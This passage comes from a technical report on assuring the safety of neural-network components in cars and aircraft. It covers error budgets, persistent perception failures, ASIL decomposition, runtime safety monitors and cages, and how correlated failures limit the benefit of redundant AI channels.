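The remaining requirement, on mean squared error, is supposed to enforce the 0.66-metre limit on lateral error. Testers calculate it by squaring the error of each correct detection and averaging the results. Shahbeigi and colleagues chose this measure because squaring gives large errors more weight.

Mean squared error also changes the unit from metres to square metres. A detector that is off by 0.8 metres in every frame has a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres. It passes because 0.64 is less than 0.66, even though the error in every frame exceeds the 0.66-metre limit.

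Changing the threshold to 0.66², or about 0.44 square metres, would fix that example but not the underlying problem. Suppose a detector is off by 1.5 metres in 143 consecutive frames out of 1,000 and perfect in the rest. Its mean squared error is 143 × 2.25/1,000 ≈ 0.32, so it passes even the corrected test, but the car has spent 1.43 seconds with a position error larger than the margin on either side of it.

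The mean squared error limits how many frames can have large errors. By Markov's inequality, the share of frames with an error over 0.66 metres is at most the mean squared error divided by 0.44. To guarantee a share below 0.027, the mean squared error would have to be below about 0.012 square metres, which is a root mean square error of about 11 centimetres. This requirement would be far more demanding and still wouldn't prevent large errors in consecutive frames. Testers can check the original requirement more directly by finding the longest run of frames with an error over 0.66 metres.

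### How long errors last

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes the correlation of detection failures between frames to lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Its tracker therefore estimates whether each object is currently "detectable", instead of treating each miss as an independent random event.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used simulations to study how perception errors affect driving. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced its perception with an artificial source of errors. In one set of tests, the car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light while the error source intermittently hid that vehicle. A two-state Markov chain, which switches randomly between "detected" and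 "missed", controlled the gaps, so the researchers could set the overall share of missed frames separately from the average length of a gap. They argue that losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same time, a difference that standard detection scores do not capture.

The same kind of model gives a more natural version of the lane-centring calculation. Suppose the network is wrong in 2.7% of frames and, once wrong, stays wrong in the next frame with probability r. The probability that all 143 frames in a given window are wrong is then 0.027 × r¹⁴², and an error lasts 1/(1 − r) frames on average.

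| r | Average length of an error | Probability that all 143 frames are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.883 | 0.09 seconds | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.95 | 0.2 seconds | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 1 second | 6.5 × 10⁻³ |

All three networks have an accuracy of 0.973, but only the first meets the budget. The second, whose errors last a fifth of a second on average, exceeds it by a factor of about 30,000. All three would pass or fail any accuracy requirement together, so developers would also need a limit on how long errors last. This model probably still underestimates how long some errors last, because it gives every error the same chance of ending, while a worn marking may stay unreadable for as long as the car can see it.

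Persistence also reduces how much evidence a recording provides. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied car detectors that use lidar on two widely used datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. When they counted each continuous recording as one independent sample, because its frames depend on each other, neither dataset was large enough to show that a detector met any of the error limits they considered.

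### Other published error budgets

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai at NASA's Ames Research Center, works from the top down for an aircraft that uses a network to detect No Entry signs, so that it can warn its pilots before they taxi into a restricted area. Losing the alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to allocate a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ each time it taxis.

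The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. With independent errors, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure as

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings the probability down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves a margin of four.

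Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them on realistic sequences. The per-image figure still has the same gap as the stop-sign limit, because a network that always misses the same tenth of signs meets the figure while failing 500 times as often as the budget allows. Pai's separate requirement on the chance of missing a whole sign would expose such a network, provided that developers test that requirement without assuming independence.

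Salay and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from measured errors to a crash rate. Their car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector running at 10 frames a second. The tracker drops a vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and by their analysis, interrupting braking for another 5 frames can be enough to cause a crash. They count any approach with at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames as hazardous, even if the misses are not consecutive. This criterion is safer than the lane-centring requirement as worded, which a network could meet while being wrong for 142 frames, right for one, and wrong for another 142.

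In tests, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of frames from crowded scenes. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The second margin is larger because the tests included only 67 crowded frames. With the raised rates, the binomial formula gives a probability of at least 14 misses of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Multiplying by the frequency of approaches, one every 500 metres, gives the final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

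That figure is a probability per frame, so it is not as close to the targets in other budgets as it looks. At 36,000 frames an hour, the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours of driving. Salay and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions, such as a stopped car at every junction, so the real rate could be much lower, but the bound is far above an acceptable crash rate.

It also assumes that misses are independent, which they consider reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises, that alone gives a failure probability of 10⁻³ per approach, ten times their combined figure. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. A later safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*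 (2025) reuses the figures of 9 and 5 misses but treats even a single miss in the region that matters as hazardous. This removes the need to model runs of errors but sets a much stricter requirement for each frame.

### Failures that happen every time

Pai explains that any randomness in these errors comes from which images the camera happens to capture, not from the network. A network that no longer learns gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and the kind used for the signs keeps no memory of earlier images. An error rate of 0.1 means that the network gets a tenth of the images the aircraft encounters wrong, and it will get those same images wrong again if it receives them again.

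Suppose that the lane-centring network mistakes a 50-metre strip of road repair for a lane marking. The car takes 1.6 seconds to pass the strip, or about 160 frames, so one strip is enough to break the 143-frame requirement. Every car with that network will make the same error each time it passes the strip, at least in similar light. The failure rate per hour is then the rate at which cars meet such strips. To stay within perception's budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a car could meet at most one in about 210 million hours of driving, and no per-frame accuracy figure helps to show that such strips are this rare.

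Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise the problem. They assign such failures a probability of 1 and require developers to eliminate them before release. If validation turns up a reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and developers must repeat the safety process. This rule is sensible for the failures that testers find, but the budget leaves out the failures they miss, which may well dominate the real failure rate.

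Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, try to estimate what remains unfound. Their system detects obstacles ahead of driverless freight trains, and it may wrongly report a clear track at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour. They calculate its failure rate from a continuous-time Markov model of its redundant channels. An hourly limit like theirs can also be converted directly into a limit per obstacle, without counting frames. If a train met one obstacle a day, it could miss at most 2.4 in a million. This method suits signs and obstacles, which a vehicle meets one at a time, better than lane markings, which it needs continuously.

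To estimate the chance of a systematic miss, developers first divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. They then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has come up at least once. Images that fit no class reveal a kind of obstacle that the network mistakes for clear track, and if there are many, developers retrain the network and start again. If there are none, the number of draws helps to set an upper limit on the probability that an undetected kind remains. This helps to quantify the risk of reproducible failures, but only for obstacles like those in the database. If the database has no images of a fallen overhead cable on the track, the test can't show whether the network would recognise one.

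## Which safety duties can be moved from the AI to simpler parts?

When developers cannot show that a network's undiscovered errors are rare enough, they can add a simpler part to stop those errors from causing harm. This makes the network's safety requirement easier to meet. How much easier depends on which errors the simpler part can detect and whether it can still prevent harm once it detects them.

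### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

ISO 26262 has a formal procedure for this, called ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, allocate them to different parts, and may then develop one or both parts to a lower ASIL. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the first edition of ISO 26262, sets out the permitted splits. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the same ones:

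| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original safety goal. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two shares always add up to the original. Engineers may split a share again, so an ASIL D requirement can end up as one B and two As. The sum is only a memory aid, because an ASIL grades how rigorously engineers develop a part, not how often the part fails.

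Each of the two new requirements must satisfy the original one by itself, so that either part alone would prevent the hazard. The parts must also be sufficiently independent, meaning that no single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, should defeat both. Otherwise, both requirements keep the original ASIL. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) restates this rule for automated driving. Running the same software twice does not normally qualify, because both copies contain the same bugs. A switch that chooses between two channels generally gets no ASIL reduction either.

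Developers want the AI to carry the lower share because the usual methods for ASIL D, such as reviewing code against a detailed specification, are of little use on a trained network. The split into D(D) and QM(D) suits them best because a conventional monitor gets ASIL D and ordinary quality management can be enough for the network. ISO also recommends giving the higher share to the safety mechanism, which is generally smaller and simpler than the function it protects. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) goes further and allows engineers, once they have established independence, to treat the network as not safety-related and develop the monitor to the ASIL first assigned to the network.

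That goes too far as a general rule. Even under the QM split, ISO requires engineers to allocate a safety requirement to the main function. Decomposition also addresses a different problem from the one networks pose. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the standard's development, explains that the method concerns systematic failures and that companies have not always applied it as intended. Rating a network QM relaxes the process for avoiding bugs, but it doesn't change how many pedestrians a correctly built network misses. The monitor has to make up for those misses, and under the "by itself" condition it must prevent the collision even when the network detects nobody.

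ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition, keeps the decomposition clause. ISO marked Part 9 for revision in July 2024 and has a working draft of its replacement.

### Monitors, backups, cages and barrier functions

Clause 10 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems, describes the main designs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition of the report. The clause favours an architecture that tolerates AI failures over one that relies only on better AI. Besides redundancy between AI models, it covers switching to a backup when a monitor detects trouble and confining the AI to safe behaviour.

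A safety monitor can check the AI's inputs, its outputs or its internal state. Input checks look for data unlike the training data, but simple limits on each input rarely reveal gaps in that data. For example, a picture of a snow-covered road can have normal brightness and contrast but be unlike anything in the training data. Output checks compare the result with a known boundary or with another model. Internal checks use signs such as neuron activations or the network's confidence, although classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

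Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, call the three types environment, behaviour and health guards. Their template excludes AI from the guards because it could make the guards' behaviour unverifiable. They also point out that a tiny change in a network's input can cause a large change in its output, and that a behaviour guard will not react if the outputs before and after the change are both within the permitted range.

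When the monitor detects a problem, it can hand control to a conventional backup, which performs less well but is easier to assure. For the battery, this could be an estimator that counts the charge flowing in and out. Sometimes the backup just cuts the power. The monitor has to act while the backup can still reach a safe state. If a car needs 33 metres to stop, for example, handing over to emergency braking 20 metres from an obstacle is too late.

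A safety cage leaves the AI in control but restricts what it can do. The simplest version is a fixed limit on the output, but it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Suppose engineers allow the battery network to differ from the charge-counting estimate by no more than 2 percentage points. This blocks large errors, but it also blocks large corrections, which were the reason for using a network. Clause 10 warns that simple limits can make the AI behave like the limiter.

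Fixed limits also work badly when danger depends on the state of the machine, because the same acceleration is harmless on an empty road and dangerous behind a stopped lorry. A control barrier function takes the state into account. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, engineers could use

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the gap, v the speed and b the braking the car can achieve. As long as h is at least zero, the car can stop in time. At 20 metres a second with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 33 metres. With a gap of 50 metres, h is about 17 metres and the AI may drive as it likes. If it holds its speed, h reaches zero after 0.8 seconds and the supervisor imposes full braking. From then on the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays at zero and the car stops right at the obstacle. A real design would add a margin for delays and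 wet roads.

A barrier function mathematically guarantees that a system that starts in the safe set stays there, provided that the model of the machine is right and the measurements of its state are accurate. The safe sets are usually conservative, so clause 10 suggests using the barrier function to trigger a switch to a conventional controller.

### How much the monitor must catch

If the AI makes dangerous errors at a rate λ and the monitor catches a share c of them, the remaining rate is λ × (1 − c). Suppose the AI errs dangerously 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours, and the target is 10⁻⁸, as it was for the lane-centring car. A monitor that catches 99% leaves 10⁻⁵, which is still 1,000 times too high. The last column of this table gives the number of errors that the monitor would have to catch in a row, with no misses, to demonstrate its coverage with 95% confidence:

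| Share caught | Dangerous errors left per hour | Errors needed for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10⁻⁵ | 300 |
| 99.9% | 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 |

At one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, collecting 300,000 of them would take 300 million hours of driving. Testers can create errors artificially instead, but the coverage figure holds only if these resemble the errors that occur on the road. A monitor tested mainly on sensor dropouts may score 99.999% and still miss most errors caused by unusual clothing.

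A more sensitive monitor catches more errors but also intervenes more often without cause. If it checks the AI ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and raises a false alarm in one check per million, there will be a false alarm about every 28 hours. If each one triggers hard braking, and one in 100 of these stops causes a rear-end collision, the monitor causes 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ collisions an hour, which is 36 times the rate of dangerous errors that remain at 99% coverage. To keep false alarms to one in 10,000 hours, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about 3 checks per billion. Bloomfield and colleagues add that frequent recovery actions reduce confidence in the system's stability and can constrain the AI so much that it becomes less effective.

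### Pairing a complex part with a possibly perfect one

Engineers can justify trust in a monitor by its simplicity as well as by testing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, argue that a part that is simple enough might have no design faults, and that engineers can use this possibility in a calculation. The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up, and either can shut down the reactor.

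They call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p_A. Channel B is either perfect, meaning that it will never fail through a design fault however long it runs, or imperfect, with probability p_B. Either channel can make the system safe, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. They then observe that B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design and gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

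probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B.

Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, they cannot claim that both will fail together only once in a million, because a demand that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a misunderstood requirement could make both channels fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, which gives the bound C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

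Assessors who doubt A may also doubt B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue to work on this dependence in a later paper on two-channel systems, which relaxes perfection to "quasi-perfection". Littlewood and Rushby describe another way to handle the dependence, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

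The argument requires only a failure probability for channel A, so channel A could be a neural network. The requirements on B are much stricter. A monitor known to miss 1% of errors is certainly imperfect, so its p_B is 1 and adding it does not lower the bound. Developers therefore cannot enter 99% coverage as p_B = 0.01.

For a monitor that watches a continuously running channel, the corresponding bound is A's failure rate times p_B, plus a term for anything the channel and monitor share, such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. If the AI errs 10⁻³ times an hour, a p_B of 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which misses a target of 10⁻⁸ even if the shared term is zero.

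Even a perfect monitor covers only the property it checks. In 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus. When the aircraft did roll that fast, the monitor worked as specified and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

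Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, while other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent unit monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the safety case. One such property is how fuel is distributed among the tanks, and monitoring it would have revealed the problem much earlier.

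### What the battery monitor leaves to the network

Skoglund and colleagues apply the monitor pattern to the AI estimator of battery charge. A conventional monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature, and can block the network's output to prevent thermal runaway. Because the estimator acts as a sensor, they take its typical failure modes from ISO 26262 and divide the countermeasures between the monitor and the AI:

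| Failure of the charge reading | Conventional checks | Left with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | Plausibility checks | Checking the range of sensor inputs |
| Constant offset | Comparison of redundant inputs, correlation between sensors, plausibility checks | Test patterns with known answers |
| Stuck at a plausible value | Comparison of redundant inputs | Online monitoring, test patterns |
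| Oscillating | Correlation between sensors | Online monitoring |

The monitor and the AI share responsibility for every failure mode, so the monitor doesn't completely relieve the AI of any of them. Skoglund and colleagues state the general rule that a monitor must be able to intervene in all failure modes of the complex part. Where it cannot, the AI component shares responsibility and keeps some safety requirements. For example, if the network reports 30% charge when the battery is nearly empty, the monitor may detect the low voltage and block the reading, but it cannot recharge the battery. If sudden loss of power on a motorway is a hazard, the network must keep the requirement that limits overestimates of charge.

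The researchers also tested how corrupted inputs affect such an estimator. They used an existing recurrent network, trained on six mixed discharge cycles, which estimates the charge from 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature. Each input is a 64-bit number scaled to between 0 and 1. In each test, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle at 25°C. They tested bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, a total of 372 combinations, and compared the estimates with those from clean data.

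Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. When they fixed bits at 1, the effect depended strongly on how full the battery was:

| Input | Most damaging bit | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44% charge |
| Current | 12 | Above about 72.6% charge |
| Temperature | 12 | Below 32.9% charge |

With bits fixed at 0, temperature faults changed the input data most but the estimate least. Engineers therefore cannot predict the network's error from the size of the input error alone.

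The number format explains some of this pattern and suggests which faults a monitor could catch. Fixing bit 11 at 1 turns a scaled voltage of 0.4 into 1.6, which a simple range check would reject. Fixing bit 13 at 0 turns 0.8 into 0.55, which is within the range, so the monitor needs a second source of information to catch it.

The tests do not show whether readings are too low during charging, which is the most important safety question because a low reading leads to overcharging. They measured the size of the errors but not their direction, and they used discharge data. Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to be illustrative for charging too, and leave the evaluation of the monitor itself to future work.

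The shared inputs need particular attention because voltage affects the network more than any other input and is one of the two inputs the monitor uses. If a single voltage sensor feeds both and sticks at a low value, the network may underestimate the charge while the monitor's voltage check fails to stop charging, leaving only the temperature measurement to protect the battery.

### Why perception is the hard case

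The battery monitor works because overheating is easier to measure than charge is to estimate. Perception has no equivalent simple check. If a network misses a pedestrian, it outputs an empty list of pedestrians, which is also the correct output on most stretches of road. To notice the omission, the monitor would have to detect pedestrians itself, and if a simple program could do that reliably, the car would not need the network.

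The barrier function has the same weakness, because it needs the distance to the obstacle. If the network misses the pedestrian and no other sensor supplies the distance, d becomes the gap to the next object the network detected. The supervisor then permits full speed, although its calculation is correct for the inputs it received.

Researchers have tried to address this by checking perception for consistency over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, monitored a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the network to detect any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the safety requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these (93.5%). In one case, glare made the network stop detecting a pedestrian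 for 12 frames. The monitor detected the failure because a pedestrian it had been tracking nearby had disappeared without leaving the area.

This is a useful result for a monitor that needs less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. But with only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. If the monitor did catch 93.5% of dangerous errors, it would reduce them from 10⁻³ an hour to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵. That estimate is generous, because the 31 failures are breaches of the rule and not all of them were dangerous. In one, the detector's confidence score for a pedestrian partly hidden by a mailbox dropped to 0.6 for three frames.

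The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. If each run lasted one minute, a 3.6% rate would produce about two false alarms an hour.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never label a true pedestrian a statue. Checking this rule requires the true label, which a simulator can supply but a car on the road does not have. The rule can therefore help with testing and retraining, but it cannot run in the car as written. The original rule also has a gap. It covers only objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so someone the network never detects may not trigger it.

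Other sensors can supply some of the missing information. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes monitors that range from comparing lidar distances with those from a stereo camera to applying a full set of safe-driving rules. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's output with a prediction from a model of the surroundings. If one sensor's output differs from its prediction, that sensor is probably wrong, but if many differ, the surroundings have probably changed. They do not report how many missed pedestrians this would catch. They give, as an example of a plausible claim, that a GPS check removes 80% of false traffic-light detections, but this check would not help with lights the network fails to detect.

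Developers can move more safety duties out of the AI by changing what the monitor has to detect. A lidar check can establish that something solid is in the lane within stopping distance without identifying it as a pedestrian. It could take over much of the duty not to drive into people, as long as it doesn't brake for steam or plastic bags too often. But it cannot take over the duty to slow down for a child at the kerb who is about to run into the road, because the lane is still empty. The requirement to recognise the child therefore stays with the network.

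## Can several AI components back each other up?

A second network could back up a network that has to recognise a child at the kerb. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, reserves this option for cases where developers have neither a conventional backup nor known safe limits. The published text, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, also lets developers combine a second network with designs that use a conventional backup or known safe limits.

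Redundant AI comes in several forms. An ensemble runs several models on the same input and merges their outputs, for example by averaging their scores. In N-version development, separate teams build versions from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. In diverse sensing, each channel uses a different kind of sensor, such as a camera in one and lidar in another.

The voting rule determines which errors become rarer. Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000, and that all errors are independent:

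| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Either of two detects someone | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Both of two detect someone | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| At least two of three detect someone | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Real systems face the same trade-off. The fused tracker's missed-detection rate in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) was about 0.3%, but its false positive rate exceeded 4% because it sometimes matched radar and camera detections wrongly.

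### Why redundancy invites weaker requirements

If two channels make independent errors, each can be much less reliable than a single channel would have to be, so each is far easier to test. Weast (2020), writing for Intel, makes this argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. One channel can drive the car using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar, so mud on a lens disables only one of them. The goal is 10 million hours between sensing failures that could cause a crash. Weast requires only 10,000 hours from each channel, multiplies the two to get 100 million hours, and estimates that 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000 hours in a few months.

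The result also depends on how long failures last. If each lasts half an hour, independent channels fail together about once in 100 million hours, and shorter failures overlap less often. Weast's arithmetic is therefore cautious enough, as long as the channels are independent.

The idea of having several programs back each other up is older than self-driving cars. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a suggestion that voting among several versions of a program would make elaborate development procedures unnecessary, and that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order.

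### What correlation does to the numbers

Let the two channels fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let r be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent. The probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p = 10⁻³ in each channel, the square root is just under 10⁻³, which gives:

| r | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
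|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | – |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 times worse |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times worse |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 times worse |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 times worse |

When failures are rare and equally common in both channels, r is roughly the share of one channel's failures in which the other fails too. At r = 0.1, the backup also fails in about a tenth of the cases that need it. To keep joint failures to one in a million, each channel could fail only about once in 100,000 times. That is ten times the failure rate allowed for a single channel working alone, whereas independent channels could each fail a thousand times as often.

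The same correction applies to Weast's car. If each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000 and r is 0.1, both fail about once in 100,000 hours. That misses the goal by a factor of 100 and is only twice as good as the 50,000 hours that Weast gives for human drivers. To meet the goal, r would have to be below 0.0009.

### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson measured how independently different versions of ordinary software fail. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project, required each program to pass 200 random tests, and then ran them all on a million more.

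Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Students had made the same mistake in four programs, which compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Rounding can make that comparison wrong in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

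Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why writing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. A randomly chosen program fails with probability p, the average of θ. Two such programs both fail with probability equal to the average of θ², which is p² plus the variance of θ, so their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

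For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Then p is 10⁻³, but both programs fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, so r is about 0.1 even though neither program was copied from the other. The average also doesn't show when joint failures are most likely. If the hard inputs come from foggy nights, both programs fail on one input in 100 throughout those nights. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could describe the problem.

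In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions built by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures become less frequent, and can even be rarer than if the versions failed independently. Developers therefore need methods that have difficulty with different inputs.

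AI coding tools have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

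Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few very poor programs, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times. At the 95th percentile, voting only reduced failures from 429 to 419, presumably because two programs in those groups had the same fault.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 12 language models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that fully independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that potential gain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that using different vendors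 is weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data. These experiments test code written by language models, so their numbers do not apply to perception, but perception networks can also share training data.

### Networks trained separately

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured r directly for pairs of small image classifiers. On handwritten letters, r was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. On small colour photographs, using separate sets lowered r from about 0.74 to 0.65. Changing the architecture made almost no difference, but the alternative was the same kind of network with only one more layer.

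They also tried penalising shared errors during training. A strong penalty brought r below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by nearly one percentage point. In the test closest to using different sensors, five networks received views of a three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average r was about 0.25, but each network misclassified 18% to 30% of the digits.

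Errors coincided most when the networks were confident. For the one-eighth of images on which the pair was most certain, r was close to 1. Mislabelled test images may explain part of this, since two networks that classified such an image correctly would both be counted as wrong. Even so, a voter should not treat two confident answers as independent evidence.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects from the nuScenes dataset. They recorded which detector found each object. Their counts give these miss rates and values of r:

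| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Adding the camera to the lidar cuts misses by two thirds at short range but hardly helps beyond 50 metres. The two sensors' misses remain somewhat correlated within every distance band, so distance is not the only thing that makes an object hard for both to detect. For instance, a person mostly hidden behind a van reflects little light to either sensor.

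These miss rates are far higher than a safety requirement would allow, partly because the test includes distant and partly hidden objects. Two detectors that each fail one time in 1,000 might share a larger or smaller proportion of their errors than these do. The counts also depend on the chosen detectors and leave out false detections and the effect of weather. Cao and colleagues leave radar to future work. The rates for the radar-camera tracker don't show how often both sensors miss the same object either, because they describe only the fused output.

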